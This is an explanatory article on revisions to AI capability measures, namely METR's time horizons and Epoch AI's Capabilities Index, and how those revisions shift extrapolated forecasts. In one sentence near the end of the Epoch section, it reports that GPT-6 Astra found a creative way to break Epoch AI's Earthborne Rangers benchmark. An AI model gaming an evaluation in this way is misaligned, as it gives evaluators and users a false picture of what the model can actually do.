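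Version 1.1 used 157 tasks from HCAST, METR's main collection of software tasks, up from 97. It kept all 66 very short tasks and reduced the number of machine-learning research problems from RE-Bench from seven to five. The additions included longer tasks, and METR removed some flawed tasks.

GPT-4's score suggests that the expansion could steepen the trend by lowering an early point, which makes later growth look faster. The original paper put chat models such as GPT-4 between 5 and 30 minutes, while Fithian gives GPT-4 about 4 minutes on the version 1.1 data. The expansion also made the human times less certain, since the share of tasks whose length is estimated rose from 12% to 29%.

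To isolate the effect of the tasks, an analyst would use only the models in both versions and fit the trend to each set of scores over the same dates. The analyst could then leave out the dropped models and add the new ones, one group at a time, to measure each group's effect. This is feasible because METR keeps version 1.0 on its page, with models up to November 2025, and publishes its raw data and code. Version 1.0 also preserves the estimates as first published. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview from the month of the change, quotes a time horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, a figure from before version 1.1.

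### The correction of March 2026

The mistake concerned regularization, a technique that penalises extreme values in a fit. Instead of maximising the log-likelihood alone, METR's code maximised

C × (log-likelihood) − β², with C = 10

The penalty pulled the slope β towards zero, which made every curve too flat. METR fixed this by raising C to 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible.

Flattening a curve has opposite effects on strong and weak models. A strong model passes most of the tasks, so the data mainly determine the upper part of its curve. A flatter curve falls more gently from there and reaches 50% at a longer task. A weak model fails most of the tasks, so flattening its curve moves the 50% point towards shorter ones. The mistake had therefore raised the time horizons of the newest models and lowered those of the oldest.

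A strong model's horizon is very sensitive to the slope, β. If the data fix a model's 80% horizon at 70 minutes, a slope of 0.6 gives a 50% horizon of 70 × 4^(1/0.6) minutes, or 11.8 hours. A slope of 0.55 gives 14.5 hours, so reducing the slope by about 8% raises the 50% horizon by 23%.

The effect on the trend was much smaller. Lowering a horizon by 20% removes about a third of a doubling. If horizons had doubled six times in two years, and the correction lowered only the final horizon by 20%, the doubling time calculated from the first and final horizons would rise from 4.0 to about 4.2 months.

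### How far the newest horizons can move

When METR made the correction, it also tested its other assumptions. In one test, it changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that every attempt at a task shorter than 15 minutes counted as a success. Although this improved the model's results, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours.

This happens because the log-likelihood heavily penalizes confident mistakes. Suppose the curve predicts 99.9% success on some easy tasks, but the model passes only 90% of its attempts. The log-likelihood is then 0.37 lower per task than it would be with a correct prediction. Predicting 40% where the true rate is 50% lowers it by only 0.02. The best fit therefore has a shallow slope, which reduces overconfidence on easy tasks but allows larger errors near the 50% point. Once the easy failures disappear, the slope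 β can rise from 0.6 to above 0.9, and the steeper curve crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

Only Opus 4.6's time horizon estimate fell substantially in this test. Weaker models fail many of the longer tasks, and those failures constrain the right-hand side of the curve. Opus 4.6 was close to the limit of the suite, so a few failures on trivial tasks could change an estimate measured in hours.

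METR tried about ten other ways of modelling success rates. One multiplied every predicted success rate by 0.995 to allow for occasional failures on trivial tasks. Others used a curve with thicker tails, minimised squared errors, or took a rolling average without assuming any formula. For recent AI models, the reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

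METR also checked how well each method predicted results on task families left out of the fit. A logistic curve with the same slope for all models predicted them best. METR's figures imply that this curve would give Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes, compared with the published 12 hours.

Opus 4.6's estimate fell to 7 hours 11 minutes when METR excluded public tasks, which raised the suspicion that the model had seen the answers in training. It passed every attempt at an RE-Bench problem about training a small chatbot, which Opus 4.5 had never solved. On another RE-Bench problem, the success rate rose from 25% to 100% between the two models. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks did not suggest that Opus 4.6 had memorised the RE-Bench problems. The model also did well on other optimisation problems of this kind. METR concluded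 that the high scores were probably genuine.

METR estimated that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. Because of this noise, many of the tasks with the longest recorded times will be shorter than recorded, so a model that passes some "20-hour" tasks may really be passing 10-hour tasks. Capping all task lengths at eight hours lowered the horizons of recent models by 10 to 15%.

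METR also used a method called SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". It cannot remove the noise from the data, but it can add more and watch what happens. METR created 200 altered data sets at each noise level λ, where λ = 1 adds as much noise as the data already contain, and fitted

horizon with added noise / observed horizon = e^(kλ)

Setting λ = −1 then gives an estimate of the noise-free horizon, equal to the observed horizon × e^(−k). For Opus 4.6, this estimate was 36% lower than the published figure. The extrapolation is fragile because adding about as much noise as was already there sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes raised it by 150%.

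The table below combines these changes for Opus 4.6. All values are 50% horizons in hours, and the first column is calculated from METR's adjusted values and percentage changes.

| Curve | All tasks | All tasks, adjusted for noise | Private tasks, adjusted for noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's logistic curve | 12.0 | 7.6 | 5.3 |
| Logistic, success capped at 99.5% | 11.2 | 7.1 | 5.2 |
| Logistic, same slope for all models | 8.4 | 7.9 | 5.6 |
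| Weibull curve | 11.2 | 6.8 | 5.2 |

METR judged that reasonable alternatives generally stay within its confidence intervals. That is true but only mildly reassuring, because the interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Every alternative estimate in the table is below the published 12 hours, and several are at the bottom of the interval. On this evidence, 12 hours was a high estimate rather than a central one.

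Accounting for the failed human attempts would instead raise the estimate. ErnestScribbler's 28 to 47% increase would bring the noise-adjusted 7.6 hours back to roughly 10 or 11. The two corrections come from separate analyses and may not combine this simply, but they show that the total error could be positive or negative. METR considered the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction.

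More tasks of the right length would have improved the estimates most, but METR was already running out of them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, described even version 1.1's enlarged task suite as nearly saturated.

### A re-analysis that moves the older models

The alternatives METR tried in March mostly affected the newest models. The re-analysis that Fithian published with Drew Nguyen in October 2026 had its largest effect on models from the GPT-4 era. It replaced the logarithm of human time with a flexible function f:

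log(p / (1 − p)) = α − βf(log t)

Here α is the ability of each AI, while β and f are the same for all of them. The function f is a spline, a smooth curve made of simple pieces, that can rise at different speeds but never fall. METR had also tried splines, but it fitted a separate one for each AI, and these did not predict better than the logistic curve. Sharing one function lets the results of all 26 AIs help determine its shape.

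A second version used item-response theory, a set of methods from educational testing for estimating test-takers' ability and question difficulty together. (The Epoch Capabilities Index uses similar methods to link benchmarks.) Each task gets its own difficulty, which may differ from what you would expect based on how long it takes humans. The statistical model also allows for similarities within families and between repeated attempts.

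Fithian and Nguyen compared both versions with the same-slope logistic curve, the best performer in METR's tests. They repeatedly fitted the models to four-fifths of the task families and predicted the rest, scoring the predictions in 12 ways. Both versions outperformed the logistic curve on all 12, but for most individual AIs the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

Much of the gain came from six AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, which fall in the region where tasks of quite different lengths are about equally hard for AIs. Some of their new horizons lie outside METR's original 95% intervals, so the finding METR published seven months earlier, that alternative estimates generally stay inside those intervals, does not extend to all the older models. For the strongest AIs, the old and new curves nearly coincide.

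The re-analysis supports the overall trend but makes the hours themselves harder to take literally. When Fithian and Nguyen rescaled their estimates of ability α to match METR's horizons as closely as possible, the two series were almost identical (R² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match). Their own horizon estimates were visibly further from METR's. METR's method may therefore measure general ability on its tasks more accurately than it measures the length of task, in human time, at which an AI succeeds half the time.

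Task difficulty rose roughly with the logarithm of the time humans take over most of the existing range, but it may not do so for tasks longer than 30 hours. If difficulty levels off there, time horizons could rise sharply with little improvement in ability.

### Longer tasks in November 2026

A month later, Kinniment and colleagues published the update, often called TH2, that extended the series into this range. According to Faisal, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, or around 40 hours. Version 1.1 had no tasks that long, so it could not have provided a reliable figure for comparison.

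A doubling time of 3.6 months means growth of about tenfold a year, compared with eightfold for a doubling time of four months. The difference is small next to the changes that a new suite and a few new models can cause, so it is weak evidence of faster progress without scores for the same models on both suites. Faisal also reports that no model met the required standard on work that depends on judgement, so the new horizons describe tasks with checkable answers.

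The human completion times may be the weakest part of the extension. Faisal describes the lengths of the new tasks as estimates, and timing enough people on weeks-long projects would be very expensive. If these estimates are as uncertain as METR's earlier ones, a "40-hour" task could easily take anywhere from 10 to 160 hours. Independent errors would partly average out over many tasks, but a shared tendency to overestimate would not. If researchers overestimated the long tasks by a factor of two while the timed short tasks were accurate, models that reach the long tasks would appear to gain an extra doubling, equal to 3.6 months of progress at the reported rate.

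## How the Epoch Capabilities Index joins old and new tests

METR extends its series by writing longer tasks, so it needs to know how long they take people. For the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI instead gathers scores on existing benchmarks, most of which other organisations run, and uses linking to infer how hard each benchmark is. This method doesn't require human times, but it makes every model's ECI score depend partly on which other models were tested on which benchmarks.

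### Two tests and three models

Suppose that model A took only an old test, model C took only a new one, and model B took both.

| Model | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | – |
| B | 88% | 27% |
| C | – | 73% |

A's 50% and C's 73% can't be compared directly because they come from different tests. B makes a comparison possible because it was scored on both. Since the model is the same, the gap between its two scores must come from the tests.

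Percentages are awkward for this purpose because they cannot go above 100, so it helps to convert each score p into log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). The scores of 50%, 88%, 27% and 73% become about 0, 2, −1 and 1. B's two results show that the new test is 3 units harder than the old one. On the old test B is 2 units better than A, and on the new test C is 2 units better than B, so

C − A = (B − A on the old test) + (C − B on the new test) = 2 + 2 = 4

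C would probably score about 98% on the old test, which it never took.

Now suppose that evaluators rerun B on the new test and get 20% instead of 27%. The new test then looks 3.4 units harder than the old one, and C's lead over A rises from 4 to 4.4, even though nobody retested C. The estimates for A and B don't change.

### The same problem in price indexes

Statisticians who compile price indexes face this problem whenever they replace an old basket of goods. Suppose the old basket's index is 120 in March, and they also price a new basket that month. If the new basket costs 3% more in April, they continue the index at 120 × 1.03 = 123.6. This is called an overlap splice because they priced both baskets in March. Chain-linking repeats the splice at regular intervals and multiplies the changes together. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, like the one for models A, B and C.

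Both methods accumulate errors. If four successive links have independent standard errors of 1 point each, the comparison between the two ends has a standard error of 2 points.

Price statisticians normally calculate a link once and keep it, so next year's prices do not change last year's index. Epoch AI recalculates all its links whenever it updates the data. This lets later results correct a bad link, but any update can also change earlier scores.

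The two methods also rest on different assumptions. When a shop sells an old phone for $400 and its replacement for $500 in the same month, an overlap splice treats the $100 difference as the value of better quality. Linking benchmarks assumes that the old and new tests measure the same ability. If the new test is all programming and B specializes in programming, the test will seem easier than it is and the estimate of C's ability will be too low.

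### The equation and the joint fit

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, extended this idea to a large table of scores. Their equation, which the ECI also uses, is

expected score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is the benchmark's slope, and σ is the logistic function that METR also uses. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes a capability gain of 2 ln 4 / α points. Epoch AI compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, with the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21, so that increase takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI.

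Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. That fills only 19% of the table, even though they left out any model with fewer than four scores. They then chose all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, so as to minimise the sum of

(actual score − expected score)²

over all the filled cells, plus a small penalty on extreme values. The calculation uses no release dates, computing budgets or human times. The rising trend in capability therefore comes from the scores themselves.

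The index estimates model capabilities and benchmark difficulties jointly, so a new result for one model can change the scores of others. If a model does surprisingly well on a benchmark, the estimated difficulty of that benchmark falls. This lowers the estimated capability of other models tested on it, which in turn changes the estimated difficulty of the other benchmarks those models were tested on. Epoch AI tells users to expect slight shifts in scores even for models whose own data have not changed.

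A single capability number fits most of the scores in the table reasonably well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the equation explained 81% of the variance on average. But the errors follow a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which involves fixing real software bugs, and worse on GeoBench, which involves working out where a photograph was taken. A model's place on the index therefore depends on how many benchmarks of each type Epoch AI includes.

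The fit also uses only one score per model from each benchmark, even from MMLU, which has roughly 16,000 questions. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would give it about twice the weight without adding any information.

### What weakens a link

The link between two tests is less reliable when few models have taken both. With many shared models, their individual quirks partly cancel, and the standard error of the link falls with the square root of their number. With only one or two, the quirks directly affect the link. Anthropic's internal version of the ECI adds many unpublished benchmarks, and a reference page titled *Epoch AI* says this version is too sparsely connected to the public data for its scores to be directly comparable with Epoch AI's.

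This problem is especially severe for new benchmarks. Nearly every model does badly on them at first, and it is hard to tell from their low scores how difficult the test is. Ho and colleagues thought that their fit probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. If so, a model that does well on a new test will tend to get a first score that is too high, and later results will lower it, which would be a noise revision.

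**Saturation.** An error of δ in a score near p changes the implied capability by about

δ / (α p(1 − p))

With ARC-AGI's slope, an error of one percentage point in the score changes the implied ECI by 0.2 points at a score of 50%, 1 point at 95% and nearly 5 points at 99%. *A benchmark is a sensor* uses a simplified version of the index to estimate the ECI implied by scores on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. A score of 50% implies an ECI of 161.6 ± 0.75, and 95% implies 176 ± 4.

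Epoch AI advertised the index at launch as "saturation-proof", which is fair in that an ECI score has no maximum and old models keep their place after a test saturates. But the index can place the best model precisely only if some of the benchmarks it uses are still hard for that model.

**Selective testing.** In the discussion of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* (2025), Epoch AI explained that it tests leading models first, so smaller ones have patchier coverage. Developers also choose which of their own results to publish, and a flattering score for one model can lower its competitors' index scores. If B's developer tries the new test several times and publishes a lucky 38% instead of a typical 27%, the new test looks half a unit easier, and C's estimated lead over A falls from 4 units to 3.5.

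Epoch AI and independent leaderboards reduce this bias by publishing their own test results, flattering or not. They help least with the benchmarks that link old and new results. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built a separate capability scale from benchmark scores that Epoch AI had collected. Ten benchmarks had enough results from before and after July 2024 to link the two periods. Developers had reported 40% of the scores on those ten, compared with 19% on the others.

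Epoch AI also keeps only a model's best result on each benchmark across settings, such as different amounts of reasoning. This is a sensible way to measure what a model can do, but it favors models tested in more settings. If five settings are equally good and each score has random error with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the best of the five scores will be 2.3 points too high on average.

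Zhu's study, which set out to measure how fast AI prices are falling after accounting for rising capability, also suggests how much weak links can matter. Zhu first estimated the difficulties of the ten linking benchmarks, then kept them fixed while fitting everything else, which resembles chain-linking more than Epoch AI's joint fit does. Six of the nine benchmarks that Zhu could test for consistency behaved differently for older and newer models. One possible reason is contamination, where the newer models had seen the questions in training.

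Without those six benchmarks, the ranking of models hardly changed (a correlation of 0.998), but the distances between models did change. Under two ways of handling errors in the capability scores, the contribution of rising capability to the measured fall in prices shrank to about half. Under a third, the estimated effect on the price trend was much smaller, with an interval that included zero, so the exact size is uncertain. Still, an index can rank models almost perfectly and get the distances between them badly wrong, and growth rates depend on those distances.

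### The two anchor models

The equation leaves the scale undetermined. Adding the same constant to every capability and difficulty changes no expected score. Nor does doubling them all and halving every slope. Ho and colleagues settled the matter by giving one old benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch AI instead gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. Every other model's ECI follows from its raw capability C:

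ECI = 130 + 20(C − C_Sonnet) / (C_GPT5 − C_Sonnet)

Suppose the raw values are 1.0 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2.0 for GPT-5 and 2.9 for a newer model. The newer model scores 130 + 20 × 1.9 / 1.0 = 168. If new results then raise GPT-5's raw value to 2.1, the newer model scores 130 + 20 × 1.9 / 1.1 = 164.5.

| Model | Raw capability | ECI with GPT-5 at 2.0 | ECI with GPT-5 at 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 0.5 | 120 | 120.9 |
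| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.0 | 130 | 130 |
| GPT-5 | 2.0, then 2.1 | 150 | 150 |
| Newer model | 2.9 | 168 | 164.5 |

The index fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150, so any change in the estimated gap between them changes all the other scores. When new evidence about GPT-5 was added, its own score stayed the same, the other models above 130 moved down, and the weaker model moved up. Progress measured in points per year would be 9% slower throughout the series.

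Uncertainty about the anchors affects other models' scores in the same way. Epoch AI gives the anchors no error bars, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. If GPT-5's raw value has a standard error of 0.05, equal to 1 ECI point, that error contributes only 0.5 points to the standard error of a model at 140, halfway between the anchors. For a model at 168 the contribution is 1.9 points, and above GPT-5 it keeps growing with a model's score.

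Comparisons between two leading models are much more reliable, since both scores share this error. In the example, a 2-point lead shrinks to 1.8 points, and the models' order cannot change.

The upper anchor has changed since the launch, when it was GPT-5 at its medium reasoning setting and Epoch AI listed different settings of a model separately. The anchor is now GPT-5 with its best result on each benchmark. If those best results had scored 152 on the launch scale, resetting that score to 150 would have lowered a model at 168 to 164.5, unless the switch also raised that model's results. Epoch AI planned at the launch to keep the anchor values as it added benchmarks, but its current documentation allows for revisiting them.

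### A changing list of benchmarks

The index started with nearly 40 benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* now lists 59, which produce scores for 264 models. The current list omits five benchmarks that Ho and colleagues used, including LiveBench and VideoMME, and replaces two others with newer versions. Fourteen of the 59 are older tests such as MMLU, for which the index relies on developers' reports. The list also includes METR's time horizons, so a revision by METR can change ECI scores, and agreement between the two series is not entirely independent evidence.

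The choice of benchmarks can change a model's score by several points even if the difficulty of each benchmark stays the same. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes a method that re-estimates models' scores from their results in one field, while keeping the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 170 for mathematics, 164 for software engineering and 166 on the general index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 on the general index but 167 for software engineering. The general index would probably shift in Astra's favour if it added several mathematics benchmarks, and in Fable 5.1's favour if it added software engineering benchmarks.

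In the first version of FrontierMath, 43% of the problems in Tiers 1–3 and 40% of those in Tier 4 contained errors. Epoch AI corrects for this by dividing each score by the highest possible score. If 43% of the problems are faulty, that maximum is 57%, so one model's raw score of 40% becomes 70%, and another's 20% becomes 35%. The gap between the two models in log odds grows from about 1.0 to 1.5. Adjusting the benchmark's slope during fitting removes some of that growth, but the correction can still change the spacing between models that took the test.

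The correction assumes that no model gets credit on a faulty problem. A model could get credit if it makes the same mistake as the problem's author or has memorised the answer.

Epoch AI has since added a corrected version 2. Both versions are on the list, but if a model has scores on both, only its version 2 score enters the fit. This avoids counting nearly the same test twice. It also removes the most direct link between the versions, the overlap that a price statistician would normally use. The fit has to connect them through the other benchmarks run on the two groups of models.

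EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports on a study by Liang Yue and Eric Vance, who ran 12 models on 5,406 MMLU questions. They confirmed errors in the answer key for 63 questions, or 1.2% of the total. These errors make little difference to a model that scores 60%. But if the highest achievable score is 98.8%, a model that scores 97% would have a corrected score of 98.2%, and at scores that high, a difference of even one point can change a model's ECI by several points.

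SWE-bench Verified has a more serious problem. According to *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026), OpenAI released it in August 2024 and retired it in February 2026, and its retirement is the most visible case of wider problems with contamination and wrong answers. The ECI still includes it. Removing it would also remove many of the comparisons that connect models from 2024 with later ones, so a flawed benchmark can be worth keeping if its flaws are small or Epoch AI can correct for them.

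To judge such cases, Epoch AI launched an auditing programme called Benchmark Reviews, announced in *The Epoch Brief* in October (Stewart, 2026). It labels benchmarks as verified, flawed, or lacking enough information to judge. The same newsletter reported that Astra had found a creative way to break Epoch AI's own board-game benchmark, Earthborne Rangers, which is also part of the index. Audits like these should make the index more accurate, but each correction also leads to revisions.

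### The change to a Bayesian model

In November 2026 Epoch AI replaced its statistical method but kept the equation and the anchors. The old method found a single best-fitting set of capabilities, difficulties and slopes. The new Bayesian method starts with a wide range of possible values for each unknown and gives more weight to combinations that would make the observed scores likely. This produces a probability distribution for each model's capability. Epoch AI publishes the mean and a 90% interval (5th to 95th percentile).

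Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, gives two reasons for the change: better-justified estimates of uncertainty and direct comparisons between models. For example, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Astra had a 72% probability of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% probability of being more capable than Fable 5.1. A 72% probability corresponds to a narrow lead, less than one point if the difference between the two models has a standard error of 1.5 points. These probabilities do not depend on the anchors, which stretch or shift the scale without changing any model's rank.

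The scores of models stronger than GPT-4 moved by about one ECI point on average. Epoch AI estimates recent frontier progress at 14 points a year, so one point equals less than a month of progress. The ordinary uncertainty in a score is larger. For example, Epoch AI's trend data give OpenAI's o1-mini a score of 136.6, with a 90% interval from 133.0 to 138.0. That five-point range equals more than four months of progress.

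An average can hide larger movements at the top, where the new method differs most from the old one. Least squares treats a miss of five percentage points as equally bad at every level. The Bayesian model gives each benchmark its own amount of noise, σ_b, and assumes that the noise shrinks near 0% and 100%:

standard deviation = 2σ_b √(μ(1 − μ))

Here μ is the expected score. On a benchmark with σ_b equal to 5 percentage points, scores vary by about 5 points when the expected score is 50%, 3 points when it is 90%, and 1 point when it is 99%. This is realistic, since a model that nearly always succeeds has little room to vary. But it gives results near the ceiling much more influence over a model's estimated capability than they had before.

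### Scores of 100%

The logistic curve approaches 100% but never reaches it, so a perfect score would imply infinite capability. The beta distribution, which the Bayesian model uses for the noise, cannot produce a score of exactly 0% or 100%. Epoch AI therefore clips the scores before fitting, recording anything above 99.9% as 99.9% and anything below 0.1% as 0.1%.

Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, argued on 17 November that this choice affects the results. An invented example shows how. Suppose that a model's other scores put it at 165, with a standard error of 2 points. It then gets 100% on a benchmark with a difficulty of 150, a slope of 0.2 and σ_b of 5 percentage points. A model at 165 should score 95% on this benchmark, so the perfect score raises the estimate. The size of the increase depends on the clip:

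| Value recorded for 100% | Most likely ECI |
|---|---|
| 99% | 167.3 |
| 99.9% | 169.4 |
| 99.99% | 170.7 |

Under least squares with the same 5 points of noise, all three choices would give about 165.5. Recording 99.99% instead of 99% changes the score by less than one percentage point, which has little effect on the squared error. The beta distribution is more sensitive to this change because it uses the logarithm of the score's distance from 100%, which is a hundred times smaller at 99.99% than at 99%.

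The example keeps the benchmark's difficulty, slope and noise fixed. The full fit would adjust them too, so the effect on a real model could be smaller or larger. Either way, Epoch AI cannot determine from the data which row of the table to use. A model with a true success rate of 95% would answer every question on a 40-question test correctly 13% of the time, so recording its perfect score as 99.9% treats a fairly lucky result as very strong evidence.

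Epoch AI limits the damage by requiring every model to have at least four scores between 10% and 90%, so each has some evidence from the informative part of the curve. But once a model qualifies, all its scores enter the fit, including the perfect ones. Nobody, including Epoch AI, commented on Tim H's LessWrong post. Epoch AI's documentation explains why the statistical model needs a clip, but not why Epoch AI chose 99.9%.

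The problem will probably grow as models improve. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, and 98% on version 2 of FrontierMath Tier 4. Both benchmarks are on the ECI's list.

### Why GPT-6 Astra went from 166 to 169

Astra first topped the index with a score of 166, ahead of Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. Astra's score had risen to 169 by 11 November, when Epoch AI announced the new method. Bogaart and colleagues do not explain the increase.

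The change of method could explain the difference, but they also write that it did not notably change the score of any frontier model. If it moved Astra's score by the average of one point, something else must account for the other two. Astra's score may have moved by more than the average, because near-perfect scores have more influence under the new method. Epoch AI may also have added results for Astra, or benchmarks on which it did well. Astra's mathematics score of 170 was already four points above its general score, so a few more mathematics tests could have raised the general score.

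A shift in the anchors is less likely to be the whole explanation. To raise Astra from 166 to 169, it would have to stretch all distances from 130 by about 8%. That would also raise Fable 5.1 from 164 to 166.8, leaving it 2.2 points behind. Astra would then be ahead with 99% probability only if the standard error of that gap were below one point, which would be unusually precise for this index. This weakly suggests that Astra gained on Fable 5.1, which new results or near-ceiling scores would explain better than a stretched scale.

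The evidence therefore does not establish the cause. Epoch AI could settle most of the question by publishing two more scores for Astra, one from running the old method on the November data and one from running the new method on the data behind the original 166. The first would isolate the effect of the method, and the second would show whether that effect depends on the data.

The missing explanation matters in practice because Claude Fable 5.2 arrived the same week with a score of 174. That is five points above Astra's 169, or about four months of progress at the recent pace. An analyst who had saved Astra's original 166 would see a gain of eight points, or almost seven months of progress.

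## What revisions do to extrapolated trends

Converting index points into months of progress is a small extrapolation. Forecasters make a larger one when they extend a capability series to predict when AI will reach some level of ability. The calculation is short, so it is easy to see how revising past scores changes the predicted date.

### From a trend to a date

If a horizon starts at h hours and doubles every D months, it will be h × 2^(T/D) hours after T months. Setting this equal to a target H and solving for T gives

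T = D × log₂(H/h)

The logarithm is the number of doublings still needed, so the wait is that number times the doubling time. Suppose the best model has a horizon of 12 hours, the doubling time is 4 months, and the target is 167 hours, about a month of full-time work. The horizon must grow 13.9-fold, which is 3.8 doublings and takes 15.2 months.

The table shows how several hypothetical revisions would change this forecast if the trend were drawn through just two models released 24 months apart.

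| Revision | Newest horizon (hours) | Doubling time (months) | Doublings needed | Wait (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 4.00 | 3.80 | 15.2 |
| Both models 20% lower | 9.6 | 4.00 | 4.12 | 16.5 |
| Only the newest model 20% lower | 9.6 | 4.23 | 4.12 | 17.4 |
| Only the oldest model 20% lower | 12.0 | 3.80 | 3.80 | 14.4 |
| Doubling time re-estimated at 5 months | 12.0 | 5.00 | 3.80 | 19.0 |

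Lowering every model's estimate by 20% doesn't change the ratio between any two estimates, so the doubling time stays at 4 months. The newest model is then 0.32 doublings further from the target, so the trend reaches the target 1.3 months later.

Lowering only the newest model also makes past growth look slower, so the doubling time rises too and the wait grows by 2.2 months. In general, if a revision lowers the newest model by r doublings, the trend originally covered n doublings, and k doublings remain, then

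delay = D × r × (n + k) / (n − r)

A uniform revision of the same size delays the date by only D × r. The difference between the two delays grows with k, because a change in the doubling time affects every remaining doubling. With a target of 2,000 hours, about a working year, the original wait is 29.5 months. The uniform revision still adds 1.3 months, while lowering only the newest model's estimate adds 3.0 months.

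Forecasters usually fit a line to more than two models, which reduces the effect of an error in any one of them. With seven models released four months apart, lowering only the newest model's time horizon by 20% delays the date at which the fitted line reaches 167 hours by 1.2 months. Lowering the newest three by 20% delays it by 2.6 months, twice the delay from lowering all seven by that amount. METR's March 2026 correction also lowered recent horizons most.

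The choice of doubling time can matter far more than any of these revisions. METR's first series gave about seven months, and its latest gives 3.6 months. From a starting point of 12 hours, the target is 26.6 months away at the first rate and 13.7 at the second.

### What the published intervals leave out

Even with an agreed doubling time of 4 months, the 167-hour target would be 19.9 months away at the low end of METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 (5.3 hours) and 5.4 months away at the high end (66 hours). Even this wide interval covers only the errors that METR's bootstrap simulates.

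The bootstrap doesn't account for future changes of method, such as a formula that METR has not yet adopted. That is how the re-analysis by Fithian and Nguyen could move some older models outside their original intervals.

A shared error in the human times would also move the target date. ErnestScribbler estimated such an error at a factor of 2.3, which would move the date 4.8 months earlier or later at a doubling time of 4 months.

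An error that METR never corrects doesn't affect a forecast of when its chart will show 167 hours, because the future values will contain the same error. But it does throw off a forecast of when an AI will be able to do a month of real work, by the full 4.8 months.

**Shared errors.** Horizon estimates for models tested on the same tasks tend to be wrong in the same direction, and adding more of these models to the trend doesn't fix this. Suppose the newest model's horizon estimate has a standard error of half a doubling, a factor of about 1.4. The next table gives the approximate standard error of the target date for models spread evenly over 24 months.

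| Type of error | 7 models | 25 models |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, equally large for every model | 2.7 months | 1.6 months |
| One shared error, growing steadily from zero for the oldest model | 3.3 months | 3.3 months |

When errors are independent, some models' estimates are too high and others are too low, so including more models makes the extrapolated date more precise. An error shared by all the models distorts the whole trend, and adding models doesn't correct it because they have the same error.

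Training could produce an error of this kind. *How to game the METR plot* points out that many of the suite's longer tasks are cybersecurity challenges and machine-learning problems, which developers have deliberately trained their models to solve. Only 14 tasks fell in the range that mattered for the best models at the time, so solving one or two more raised a model's horizon significantly. If developers do more of this targeted training each year, the horizons will increasingly overstate what newer models can do on other work, and the trend will look too steep.

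A publisher can account for some of the shared error by resampling the tasks for all models at once and refitting the trend each time. This captures chance variation in the choice of tasks but not a bias that runs through the entire suite, because every resample comes from that suite.

### Which vintage to fit

A forecaster must also decide which version of the past data to fit the trend to, and usually chooses the latest. In *The Use and Abuse of “Real-Time” Data in Economic Forecasting* (working paper 2001, journal article 2003), Koenig, Dolmas and Piger argue that this is generally a mistake.

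They predicted US GDP growth in the current quarter from monthly figures for employment, industrial production and retail sales. They fitted the same equation to different versions of the data, made forecasts for the 32 quarters from 1990 to 1997, and compared the forecasts with GDP growth as measured in January 1999. "Latest" in the table means the latest figures available when they made each forecast.

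| GDP data used for fitting | Monthly data used for fitting | Typical forecast error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| First release | As they stood in each past quarter | 1.40 |
| First release | First release | 1.59 |
| Latest | As they stood in each past quarter | 1.62 |
| Latest | Latest | 1.71 |

Most professional forecasters used the method in the bottom row. Its weakness is that the equation relating employment to GDP is fitted to heavily revised employment figures, but the forecaster then feeds it this month's unrevised figure. Revisions to employment and GDP can also be correlated, which can make employment look useful for forecasting when its early figures are not.

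For GDP, Koenig and colleagues recommend fitting to first releases even when the aim is to predict the revised figure. If revisions are pure news, nothing known at the time could have predicted them, so they only add scatter around the line, and leaving them out makes the coefficients more precise. The benefit is largest in small samples. In a simplified version with one monthly indicator, Koenig and colleagues calculated that using first releases would reduce the variance of the forecast error by only 0.7% with 200 observations but by 6.5% with 20, which is much closer to the length of a capability series.

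The argument depends on revisions being unpredictable, and the paper's evidence for that was mixed. The monthly indicators did not significantly predict revisions to GDP growth (p = 0.45). Adding the first GDP estimate as a predictor gave a result that just missed significance at the 5% level (p = 0.055).

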